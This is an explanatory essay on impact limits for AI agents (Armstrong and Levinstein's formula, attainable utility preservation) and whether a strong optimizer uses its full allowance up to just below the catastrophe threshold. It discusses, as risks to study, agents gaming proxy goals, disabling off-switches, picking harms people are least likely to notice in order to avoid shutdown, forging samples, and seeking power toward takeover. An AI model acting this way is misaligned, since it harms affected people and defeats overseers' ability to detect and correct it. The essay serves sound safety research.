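# Do Limits on AI Side Effects Push Harm to Just Below the Catastrophe Threshold?

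## What an impact limit is

An impact limit restricts how much an artificial agent may change the world while it carries out a task. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way to make a very capable agent safe without first teaching it what people value. The designers give the agent an ordinary goal, add a formula called an impact measure that scores how much each possible plan would alter the world, and then forbid or penalize the plans with high scores. They usually want the measure to be value-agnostic, meaning that its definition contains no information about what humans care about.

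*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with three harmless-sounding goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue each of them roughly as its designers intend. A very powerful one could take control of the Earth's resources to make paperclips and then start on the other planets. It could end spam by shutting down the internet, or eliminate the cancer by killing the patient. None of these plans violates the goal as written, because it is only a proxy goal, an objective that captures part of what the designers want. Existing systems have the same problem on a small scale. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) cites a racing agent whose designers rewarded progress along the track. The agent collected the checkpoint rewards instead of finishing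 the race.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose a single general restriction, that an AI must leave the world roughly as it would otherwise have been. An AI under this restriction makes a few more paperclips and does nothing disruptive. The restriction replaces the more obvious fix, a list of prohibitions against killing people, imprisoning them, making them unhappy or taking away their liberty. Such a list has to grow with the agent's power, because a more powerful agent can bring about more outcomes that nobody thought to forbid.

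*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes the hope that low impact is an easier target than the full range of human values. People may also disagree about it less. In the review's example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact, whether or not they thought it was good.

### The formula and the box

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's overall objective as

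U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the ordinary goal, such as the number of paperclips. R is the penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily that penalty weighs against the goal. The agent picks whatever makes U largest.

u has an upper bound that the agent can easily get close to, while the penalty R has no upper bound. If u could grow forever, a big enough pile of paperclips would outweigh any penalty. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and a thousand paperclips already bring it to 0.99. Turning the whole planet into paperclips can then add at most 0.01, while the penalty for doing so can be arbitrarily large.

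To compute R, the agent compares the world with a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the "on" signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X if the signal gets through and ¬X if it does not. The AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

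"Different" cannot mean different in every atom, since any action at all rearranges particles, and chaotic processes such as the weather spread the disturbance. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large, but anything could have tipped such an election, and they do not want to count it. They propose describing the world by millions or even billions of large-scale variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables agree. One candidate for the penalty is then

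R = the maximum, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w. In words, R is the largest gap between how likely any combination of values is with the AI on and how likely it is with the AI off. The agent estimates this gap itself. Nobody needs to care about the brightness of the South Pole for the method to work. Armstrong and Levinstein's bet is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the variables, so that the penalty catches it before it starts on sweeping changes.

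They also describe this geometrically. The variables span a space with very many dimensions, and the world without the AI is a point in it. Around that point is a box of allowed change. The AI must stay inside the box but may move anywhere within it to pursue its goal. Around the box is the safe zone, and the box "hopefully should reside wholly within" it. Safety depends heavily on that hope, because nothing in the construction guarantees it. The choice of variables and of the penalty sets the walls of the box, whereas the edge of the safe zone depends on what people can survive.

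### Baselines

A world where the AI was never switched on is only one possible baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what an agent does. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated environments made of squares.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works when only the agent changes the world. In one of the gridworlds, however, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, and eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change from the starting state. An agent with this baseline has a reason to push the dish off the belt so that the customer can't eat it.

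An inaction baseline compares the actual world with the one in which the agent had done nothing from the beginning, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's choice. The sushi gets eaten in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline causes a problem when a vase on the belt will smash at the far end unless the agent rescues it, and the agent earns a reward for the rescue. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent's best plan is to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. Naiff and Goel point out that offsetting is not always bad, since a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

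*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to smash it afterwards. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the comparison at that step shows no difference, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results. Even so, doing nothing can be a poor standard of harmlessness. Naiff and Goel note that a self-driving car about to enter a curve would crash if it did nothing.

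### Attainable utility preservation

Stepwise inaction is part of the best-known impact measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alex Turner developed with several co-authors. AUP tracks how well the agent could still achieve other goals, rather than particular things like air pressure or vases. Spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine gets in the way of every product it could have made. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps many goals within reach will probably also keep within reach the goal its designers should have given it.

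In the simplest version there is one auxiliary goal besides the agent's main one, and the score for taking action a in situation s is

score(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

The first term, r(s, a), is the reward for the main goal. Q(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect to collect for the auxiliary goal if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Q(s, ∅) is the same quantity if the agent did nothing now. The action's measured impact is the difference between these two Q values, and λ has the same role as μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. With several auxiliary goals, the penalty is the average of the differences.

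Suppose the agent could collect 10 points for the auxiliary goal after doing nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, lowers that to 4, so the penalty is 6λ. Seizing a warehouse full of tools raises it to 30, so the penalty is 20λ.

The measure penalizes gains in ability, as with the warehouse, even though nobody minds an agent becoming more capable of doing what they want. Turner and colleagues include this penalty so that designers can correct an agent. If designers are about to switch an agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve anything, so hiding somewhere in the factory greatly increases what it can attain. A measure that penalized only losses would let it hide without penalty. The absolute value in the formula makes the measure penalize gains too, including those from acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal.

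The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything that people value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small gridworlds, and five were enough. Their later paper used SafeLife, a game built on grids of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and a single auxiliary goal that a program had generated from random exploration. On one task, the AUP agent collected 111% of the reward of an ordinary agent and caused 39% of its side effects. On another, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, so the protection varies a lot within one game. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with the scores of separate overseers.

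### Hard limits and graded penalties

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula and AUP both subtract a charge from the agent's score. A designer can also simply draw a line. Let R from here on stand for the amount of impact that the designer is willing to accept, and no longer for Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. A hard limit gives the agent this rule:

choose the plan with the highest utility among those with impact ≤ R

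A graded penalty gives it this one:

choose the plan with the highest value of utility − impact / R

"Utility" here is the score on the proxy goal. In the first rule, R is a boundary, and impact within it is not penalized. In the second, R sets how much extra impact the agent may cause for one extra unit of utility, and 1/R takes the place of μ. Raising R allows the agent more impact under either rule.

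A made-up paperclip company shows the difference, with R set at 10.

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Under the hard limit | Score under the graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | allowed | 0 |
| Tune the existing machines | 0.60 | 1 | allowed | 0.50 |
| Buy out the neighbouring workshops | 0.80 | 4 | allowed | 0.40 |
| Corner the region's steel and electricity | 0.85 | 9 | allowed | −0.05 |
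| Take over the world's industry | 1.00 | 100 | forbidden | −9.00 |

The agent with the hard limit corners the steel and electricity, since that is the most productive plan the limit allows. The agent with the graded penalty tunes its machines, but if R were 40, it would buy out the workshops, because the penalty per unit of impact would then be smaller.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to constraints for general use because a strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, no matter how much anyone wants one. With a penalty, a large reward can outweigh breaking the eggs, while a small saving of time doesn't outweigh breaking a vase. This argument depends largely on the ban being strict, though. A hard limit with a generous R permits breaking both the eggs and the vase.

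### Catastrophes and everyday side effects

How generous R should be depends on what the designer wants to prevent. The broken vase, the wrongly deleted file and the damaged machine are everyday side effects. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of an AI eliminating humanity or taking control of the world's resources. The catastrophe threshold is the level of true impact at which harm becomes catastrophic. True impact is a plan's actual effect, and measured impact is the value the impact measure assigns to it. The agent's rule can refer only to measured impact.

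A designer might reasonably aim the limit at catastrophes alone, because all useful work changes something. A cure for cancer reduces hospital incomes and increases the population, and an agent that paints cars pink will surprise their owners. A limit strict enough to prevent every broken vase would probably prevent these effects too, leaving an agent that does nothing. To allow only the welcome effects, the designer would have to specify which ones are welcome, and that requires the knowledge of human values that the impact measure was meant to do without.

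Ordinary mistakes can also be corrected. Turner and colleagues describe designing an agent as a repeated game in which the designers set a goal, watch what happens and correct the goal. A robot that goes to the wrong place uses up one round, but a catastrophe may end the game. Turner has also argued that catastrophes require an agent to gain power, which would make them very different from ordinary work. On this view, the limit can be far above the level of everyday accidents, and the designers accept some sub-threshold harm, meaning damage too small to count as a catastrophe. That damage could still be serious, for example a ruined town or a poisoned river.

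This would be easier to accept if the agent's goal were a reliable guide to what people want. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. This is a problem for the proxy goal, as the racing agent showed, and also for the impact measure, since a plan can score low on measured impact and still do great damage.

Both threats grow with the strength of the search. A strong optimizer searches a very large set of plans and takes the one that scores highest. Under a hard limit that stops only catastrophes, that set includes every harmful plan whose measured impact is below the limit, and the agent faces no extra penalty for choosing one. The limit may well prevent the catastrophe, but how a strong optimizer will act below it remains an open question.

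## The case that a strong optimizer uses its whole allowance

An agent under a hard limit isn't penalized for impact below it, so it has no reason to leave any of its allowance unused. If one more unit of impact improves its score by a millionth, the agent will cause it. Its designers would have stopped earlier because they care about harms like a ruined town or a poisoned river, but the agent's goal doesn't include those harms, and a limit aimed at catastrophes doesn't cover them. When Turner first proposed AUP, he acknowledged that a safe impact measure might leave us with arbitrarily intelligent, misaligned agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. The objection is that those bad things will be as big as the limit permits.

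This objection conflates three claims: that measured impact will end up at the limit, that real harm will end up there, and that the agent will cross the true catastrophe threshold. They need different assumptions, and any one can be true while the others are false.

### Why the best plan lies on the limit

Suppose that a plan with impact x earns the agent a score of

u(x) = √x / 10

and that catastrophe begins at x = 100. Suppose also, for now, that the impact measure is perfect, so that measured impact equals true impact. The designers set the hard limit at 90.

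| Impact x | Score u(x) | Rate of gain per extra unit of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 49 | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| 90 (the limit) | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 100 (catastrophe) | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The agent picks 90. For any plan with an impact below 90, a plan with slightly more impact is still within the limit and scores higher, so no plan below 90 can be the best.

A plan with an impact of 25 would have earned 0.50, about 53% of what the agent earns at the limit, for well under a third of the impact. Going from 80 to 90 adds only about 0.05 to the score. A person who cared about side effects would probably stop long before that, but nothing in the agent's objective offsets the extra 0.05.

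The square root is a favourable case for the limit because the gains shrink quickly as impact grows, but the argument holds for any score that keeps rising with impact. If the score were x/100, or rose by only a billionth per unit, the agent would still pick 90. If the designers lowered the limit to 50, the agent would move to 50 and score 0.71 under the square root.

Let f(x) be the best score the agent can get from any plan with an impact of x or less. f never falls as x grows, because a larger allowance keeps all the old plans available and may add new ones. The limit "binds" if loosening it would let the agent score higher. The agent uses its whole allowance when every plan with less impact scores lower than the best plan at the limit. If f levels off before the limit, some plan below the limit scores just as well.

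The shape of f depends on which plans the agent can find. The paperclip company had four plans besides doing nothing, with impacts of 1, 4, 9 and 100, so its f has four steps. Under a limit of 95, its agent would still corner the region's steel and electricity, at an impact of 9, because it knows of no plan between that and taking over the world's industry. A stronger optimizer would find a plan for taking over half of the world's industry, then one for three quarters, and so on until it found one with an impact just under 95. So agents should end up closer to the limit as their search gets stronger, and an agent that stays well below its limit today may not have found the plans that would use the rest of it.

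### Goals that leave part of the allowance unused

The crowding doesn't happen if extra impact stops helping the agent achieve its goal. An agent that translates a letter can produce an excellent translation while changing almost nothing else, and more impact wouldn't improve it. Suppose the score rises as √x / 5 until x reaches 25 and then stays at 1. Every plan from 25 to 90 gets the same score. An agent that chooses at random among these plans could still land on 90, so the designers need a rule for breaking ties. Choosing the tied plan with the least impact doesn't lower the score.

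However, a goal can be harder to satisfy than it looks. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom must fill a cauldron with water, a task that seems to end when the cauldron is full. But an agent that maximizes the *probability* that the cauldron is full never finishes, because it can always raise that probability, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by adding a second broom, a better water gauge or a guard at the door.

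Under a hard limit with no penalty on impact, an agent with Armstrong and Levinstein's bounded paperclip goal can likewise spend the rest of its allowance chasing the last 0.01 of the score. An upper bound on the score therefore doesn't prevent crowding unless the score reaches its maximum at a modest level of impact. One way to achieve this is to give full marks to any plan with at least a 99% chance of a full cauldron.

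More impact can also make the agent's goal harder to achieve. A company that buys up its suppliers attracts regulators and competitors, and beyond some size each new purchase may lower its profits. The best plan then stops at that size, which could be far below the impact limit. This protection depends on other people pushing back, so it probably weakens as the agent gets better at dealing with them.

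Economists call the extra score an agent would gain if its limit rose by one unit the shadow price. If the score peaks or levels off before the limit, the shadow price is zero. In the square-root example, it is about 0.005 at the limit of 90. This is small, but any positive shadow price is enough to bring the agent to the limit. Designers can also use it to estimate how much score they would lose by tightening the limit slightly.

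Whether measured impact ends up at the limit therefore depends mostly on the goal. A strong optimizer has a use for almost any allowance if its goal is open-ended, such as profit, output or certainty, or if extra resources would help it reach the goal. It has little use for a large allowance if the task has a clear finishing point and the designers write that point into the score.

### Why allowed impact can be harmful

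An agent that uses its whole allowance doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. It could have an impact of 90 by curing a disease. So harm will cluster at the limit only if the plans the agent prefers also do more damage as their impact grows.

The main reason to expect this is that the agent's goal is incomplete. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the second of whom worked with Turner on AUP, proved a theorem in 2020 about what happens to the things that a goal leaves out. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as clean water, housing or the number of paperclips. Their assumptions are these:

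- People want more of every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The agent's goal rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one that people care about.
- The agent keeps improving the world according to its goal, and only physical possibility holds it back.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Intuitively, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can take a little more from it and use that for something the goal mentions, so the process hasn't settled. They also worked out the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete goal indefinitely makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

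To see what a hard limit does, suppose a valley's river supplies 12 units of water, and the factory, the farms and the town each get 4. The agent's goal is only to increase factory output, which rises with the factory's water. With no limit, the agent ends up sending all 12 units to the factory.

Now suppose that the designers measure impact as the number of units diverted from their present use. Diverting all 4 of the town's units would leave it with no water, which is the catastrophe they want to prevent, so they set the limit at 3. The agent diverts 3 units, since anything less would leave the factory with less water. If it takes 1.5 units each from the farms and the town, both can probably cope. But if the town's pipe is slightly easier to tap than the farms' ditches, the agent takes all 3 units from the town, which is left with a quarter of its supply. Both plans have a measured impact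 of 3, so the limit allows the second plan even though it leaves the town in serious trouble.

This example depends on the theorem's assumptions, which don't always hold. If a third of the river leaked away before anyone used it, the agent could raise the factory's share by mending the channel, and nobody would lose. The damage would start only when there was no more waste to recover. If the factory's workers lived in the town and needed to drink, taking the town's water would reduce output, so the agent would leave some of it alone. The theorem also describes an agent that continues indefinitely, whereas an agent under a limit stops partway. It supports the claim that once the easy gains are gone, further gains come at the expense of things the goal omits, but it doesn't give the amount of harm the agent will have done by the time it reaches the limit.

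### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named two problems that make the valley's fate look less like bad luck.

*Edge instantiation* is the tendency of the highest-scoring plan to lie at an extreme of what is possible, where people would find it bizarre or terrible. Sending the entire river to the factory is one such plan. The idea has an exact version in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when the score and all the restrictions are straight lines. In problems like the valley's, some corner of the region of allowed plans always has the best score.

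A hard limit cuts off part of that region, which creates new corners. In the valley, the agent chooses how much to take from the farms and how much from the town, with a total of 3 or less. The corners on the limit are "all 3 from the farms" and "all 3 from the town", and the even split lies on the line between them. If the two sources are equally convenient, the agent has no preference among these plans. Any difference, such as a slightly shorter pipe, makes one of the corners best. So an agent at the limit tends to concentrate its impact in whichever place is most convenient for its goal, and the people there bear most of the harm.

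Real problems are rarely this linear. If each extra unit from the same source were harder to extract than the last, the agent might well spread its diversions across several sources. But it would still be choosing what was most convenient for the factory, which may not be best for the town.

When designers forbid an agent's favourite plan, it turns to the next-best one, which is often a similar plan that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. This is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If the designers forbid the paperclip company's agent from buying every steelworks in the region, it may sign exclusive contracts with all of them. If they forbid exclusive contracts, it may buy the railway that carries the steel.

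An impact limit is meant to prevent this by ruling out plans based on their size, which is an advantage over a list of prohibitions. The purchases, the contracts and the railway would all be too large if each gave the agent control of the region's steel. But the closest alternative to a plan that is too large is often the same plan, scaled down until it fits. If taking over the world's industry has an impact of 100 and the limit is 90, the agent looks for the largest takeover with an impact of 90. That may be a less complete takeover, or one that leaves out a few industries that contribute little to making paperclips.

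With a catastrophe this close to the limit, the next-best plan could plausibly be a near-catastrophe. If very different plans also served the goal well, the agent might switch to one of those. A designer can't tell which will happen from the limit alone, because it depends on how the scores of all the allowed plans compare. Yudkowsky also warned that any flaw in the impact measure gives the agent an incentive to look for plans that exploit it.

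### Harm far below the limit

In the examples so far, harm has grown with measured impact, but it doesn't have to. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to its rate of production. Many reactions can make the product, each with its own mixture of waste. To protect the environment, the designers penalize the mass of waste that the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. The penalty counts a kilogram of toxic waste the same as a kilogram of harmless waste, such as oxygen.

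Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose that the plant can run one reaction at a time:

| Reaction | Output at full speed | Waste at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 tonnes of oxygen |
| B | 98 | 8 tonnes of poison |

With no restriction, the agent runs reaction A and harms nobody. Then the designers add a hard limit of 10 tonnes of waste. Reaction A can now run at only a sixth of full speed, for an output of about 17. Reaction B fits within the limit at full speed, so the agent switches to B and releases 8 tonnes of poison. It uses less than its whole allowance but does more harm than it would with no limit.

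In the square-root example, the limit held back an agent that would otherwise have gone on to cause a catastrophe. But at the plant, the limit causes the harm, because it rules out the large, harmless plan and leaves the small, poisonous one.

A graded penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the designers subtract λ points for every tonne of waste. The agent switches from A to B once λ goes above about 0.04, and shuts the plant down once λ goes above about 12. Between those values, it releases poison. Below 0.04 it runs the harmless reaction, but only because that reaction happens to be slightly more productive. Lindner and colleagues likewise conclude that their plant, depending on λ, either stands idle or risks releasing toxic waste. A better optimizer wouldn't remove the side effects they study, which they define as effects that would still occur if an oracle found the best possible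 policy for the reward.

A defender of impact limits could fairly reply that mass is a crude measure nobody would use. AUP would do better at the plant if some of its auxiliary goals depended on a clean river, because the poison would make those goals unachievable while the oxygen would not. But AUP tracks what the *agent* could still achieve, and a machine may be able to do most things just as well beside a poisoned river. Lindner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary goals that reflect how much the designers care about different side effects. They add that specifying such goals is an open problem, since the designers could get them wrong just as they could the original goal.

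On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna gives a smaller example, which she credits to Stuart Armstrong. An agent walks past a swimming pool and knocks a bucket of water into it. People probably don't mind if the water was ordinary, but they do if it was special in some way. An impact measure can treat these cases differently only if it has some information about what people want. Krakovna, crediting Rohin Shah, thinks an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She doesn't regard this as fatal, because designers could build human preferences into the measure through the features of the world it covers or the weights it gives them. She is less certain that this would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general.

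A reader of Turner's original proposal for AUP raised a much worse possibility. Causing extreme suffering may involve very little physical change, so for some goals extortion could be the plan with the least impact. Turner replied that extortion would normally bring the agent power, which AUP penalizes, and that the agent would have trouble keeping it secret from the people who could switch it off. He also said that preventing temporary harms of this kind would be a bonus, not the measure's main purpose. His first reply is a decent reason to doubt this scenario, but in the second he concedes that the limit isn't meant to stop every serious harm.

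So measured impact collects just below the threshold, but harm does so less reliably. In the valley, the harm comes at the limit. At the chemical plant, it comes at 8 tonnes out of an allowed 10, and it would have come at 2 tonnes if a reaction with that little waste had been nearly as productive. A designer who checks only the plans close to the limit could miss the most harmful ones.

### What it takes to cross the threshold

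An agent that uses its whole allowance will not cause a catastrophe unless something else is wrong. If the limit is 90, the catastrophe threshold is 100 and the measure of side effects is accurate, the agent can stay at 90 indefinitely.

The designers may have misjudged where catastrophe begins. If the threshold is really at 85, an agent with a measured impact of 90 crosses it while obeying its limit. The impact measure may also underreport. A plan with a measured impact of 90 has a true impact of 100 if the measure misses a tenth of the true impact. An agent with a measured impact of 25 is much safer against both mistakes, because it would reach catastrophe only if the threshold were as low as 25 instead of 100, or if the measure missed at least three quarters of the plan's true impact.

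The crowding therefore matters for catastrophe mainly because it uses up the margin for error. Suppose the designers think there is a 5% chance that the true threshold is between 25 and 90. If the agent stops at 25, it avoids catastrophe even if the threshold is in that range. If it always goes to 90, it raises its score from 0.50 to 0.95 but has, by their estimate, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

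## The case that blocking catastrophes is enough

The designers who set the limit at 90 could answer that it worked. The catastrophe at 100 didn't happen, and they never expected the limit to protect rivers. When Turner introduced AUP in 2018, he also counted it as success if unaligned agents, whose goals differ from what people want, "do small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". Nobody knows how to write down everything people want, so small bad things may be the best designers can get for now.

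This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the small harms stay small even when the AI is a strong optimizer, and if people can recover from them. Turner argues for each condition in his later work, and both arguments depend on his explanation of why an AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Why catastrophes might come only from seeking power

Turner defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. An objective catastrophe does this to many agents with different goals. An asteroid strike is objective because it would leave a person, an AI and a trout all unable to survive and look at blue things.

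Agents also take this ability from one another. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their goals are identical, but they compete, like two people who both want the last cup of coffee. Ogre could do more if Giant weren't using up resources, so Ogre gains by getting rid of Giant. The same competition for resources affects most agents, though few seek power for its own sake.

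The argument then goes like this:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control over the future.
2. An agent whose goal leaves people out has no reason to stop at what they can spare, so beyond some point its gains are their losses.
3. The best plan for such a goal therefore tends to take control away from people, which is a catastrophe for them.
4. Unless the goal rewards hurting people for its own sake, the agent has no other reason to take that control.
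5. If gaining power no longer pays, the agent has no reason to cause a catastrophe.

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020) claims, "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An optimal policy is the course of action that scores best on the goal. The post allows for exceptions. A goal that is best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war without gaining anything. The conjecture is about what optimization favours, and it considers one capable AI at a time, so it leaves out harms that accumulate across many agents.

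The fifth step requires a stronger claim than the conjecture as worded. Joe Collman, a commenter on the post, compared the conjecture to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That is true, but oxygen alone wouldn't save them, because other conditions on the moon would kill them. Collman thought Turner meant the stronger claim that whenever the best plan for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. He worried that readers would accept the weak version and then draw conclusions that only the strong one supports.

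Krakovna has given an example of a catastrophe in which the AI gains no power. Suppose an AI in a biology laboratory earns its reward by designing new viruses, and one of them escapes and kills most life on Earth. Krakovna noted that the disasters people already worry about, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, don't require anyone to take over the world. She was objecting to a version of AUP that measures only the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal. That version would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

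Rohin Shah, who is sympathetic to the conjecture, thinks the main aim should be to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, without trying to guarantee that they never make mistakes. Treating these as separate problems is reasonable, but a strong optimizer can make them hard to separate. If careless handling of viruses speeds up its work, the agent has a reason to be careless, and limiting its power doesn't remove that reason.

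### The gap between ordinary plans and catastrophic ones

If the conjecture is right, plans may fall into two groups. Turner wanted an impact measure to rate catastrophes as high impact and reasonable plans as low impact. In his example, a paperclip agent that loses points for gaining power wouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself. It would make small improvements to how it already produces paperclips, which hardly change what else it could do.

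Suppose that tuning the machines has a measured impact of 1, a better grade of steel brings the total to 2, and the next plan that produces more paperclips is a world takeover with an impact of 1,000. The agent then behaves the same under a limit of 10 as under a limit of 900. Using more of its allowance wouldn't produce more paperclips, so the crowding described earlier doesn't happen. Turner also has a theorem that uses this gap in impact to show when designers can safely loosen a limit gradually.

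Half-finished takeovers are unstable, which is a decent reason to expect such a gap. An agent that seized half of a region's steelworks by force would soon have the police and the government against it, and it would need much more power to keep what it had taken. If the limit prevents it from gaining that power, the plan fails and scores badly, so a strong optimizer might avoid such plans.

But this applies mainly to power that an agent takes openly. A company can control a region's water or freight for decades without anyone overthrowing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that most people pursue money and other forms of power, but many fewer would rob a bank and very few want to rule the world. He is arguing that seeking some power doesn't imply seeking a catastrophic amount. There are also many ways to seek power between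 earning a salary and ruling the world, and some of them are profitable and harmful.

Another commenter on Turner's post, Charlie Steiner, raised a worry very close to crowding. He wrote that a powerful agent that avoids only objective catastrophes would still have an incentive to dethrone humans, since that is about the worst thing for people that isn't bad for every kind of agent. Turner answered that he didn't plan to have an agent optimize for "not an objective catastrophe". The concept was only a tool for thinking, and the agent would instead be penalized for gaining power. That deals with Steiner's version of the problem, but under a hard limit on power, an agent could still have a reason to gain all the power the limit allows.

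Shah doubts that a measure can be both value-agnostic and useful. In 2019, he added safety as a third goal and wrote that he expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two. This implies that many useful plans score about the same as some catastrophic ones. If there were a wide gap between their scores, designers could set the limit inside it and lose almost no usefulness. The gridworlds in which Turner tested AUP can't settle the disagreement over whether this gap exists, because each contains only a few plans, and a person chose them.

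### Agents that people can still switch off

The second argument is that people who keep their power can correct mistakes. If an agent hasn't gained power over them, they can watch what it does and switch it off when they don't like it. Turner worked through an example in which AUP stops an agent from preventing people from switching it off.

The agent stands on the left of three squares in a row and earns 1 point if it reaches the right-hand square. It believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off first. It has three auxiliary goals, one for standing in each square. If the agent does nothing and the person switches it off, it can achieve none of them. If it disables the switch, it can achieve any of them. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

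⅓ × 0.95 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.95

Turner divides this by an allowance of 0.5, which gives a penalty of 1.9. The agent gets at most 1 point for reaching the square, so it leaves the switch alone. The penalty still works if the person surprises the agent. If the agent thought there was only a 0.1% chance of a shutdown and then saw the person reach for the switch, it would raise its estimate, and the penalty for disabling the switch would again be about 1.9.

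The off-switch also gives the agent a reason to behave. If people promise to switch it off when they see something bad, it can lose the rest of its score by behaving badly. Turner calls this an approval incentive. In 2018, he wrote that an agent would do small bad things only if it were "practically sure we won't find out".

He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes which harms a strong optimizer would choose. Suppose the agent expects to earn another 0.6 points from the rest of its task, and a harmful shortcut would add 0.03. If there is a probability p that people will notice the shortcut and switch the agent off, it loses 0.6p points on average by taking it. Ignoring any impact penalty, the agent takes the shortcut whenever p is below 5%. A chemical that turns the river orange may have a 60% chance of being noticed, while one that causes kidney disease after twenty years may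 have a 1% chance, so the agent would use only the second. Among the harms the limit allows, approval incentives therefore steer the agent towards those that people are least likely to discover.

Turner listed an agent's concealment of its effects among the tactics that could defeat AUP. He suggested a check that heavily penalizes any action that doesn't bring the main goal closer than doing nothing would. An agent that forged water samples might fail this check, since forging samples makes no paperclips, but it might pass if the forgery kept people from switching it off. The agent that chooses the slow poison doesn't need to forge anything, because its ordinary production step causes the harm.

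Switching an agent off doesn't undo what it has already done, either. If doctors discover the kidney disease after twenty years, the designers can give the next agent a better goal, but the patients are still ill. People also have to be willing to use the switch. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worries that in a fast-changing world people may have little idea what is going on and still feel unable to step back, because they don't expect others to give them time.

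### The assistant that keeps its patient healthy

One reader of Turner's work on AUP asked about an AI assistant meant to keep someone healthy. Its designers wrote its goal badly, so it scores best if the person is dead, because a dead person can't get sick. Killing the person wouldn't give the assistant any power, and it would probably lose some because other people would switch it off. The reader added that the same could happen with any goal that an agent can achieve by destroying things.

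Turner agreed that "the agent might still do bad things", but replied that such deaths aren't catastrophes as he had defined them. He was using a definition similar to Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's whole future, and he said the assistant was not an existential threat.

That definition permits a great deal of harm. The conjecture requires humanity's long-term ability to get what it wants to remain reasonably high. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered, so it probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe. If the assistant looked after a hospital or a city, and its goal rewarded the death of every patient, it could do to all of them what it did to one person, and humanity's prospects might be hardly worse. For each patient, death is a catastrophe even by Turner's definition, because it destroys their ability to get anything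 they want.

TurnTrout argued that human values are fragile but that people's ability to get what they want is much less delicate, partly because it seems unrealistic that a single past event could partly ruin the whole universe for us forever. Martín Soto, commenting on the conjecture, replied that this "does sound realistic" for extreme suffering, such as the Holocaust. On this view, people can keep improving the future and still think that nothing they do will outweigh what happened, so recovery is a poor test of how bad a harm was.

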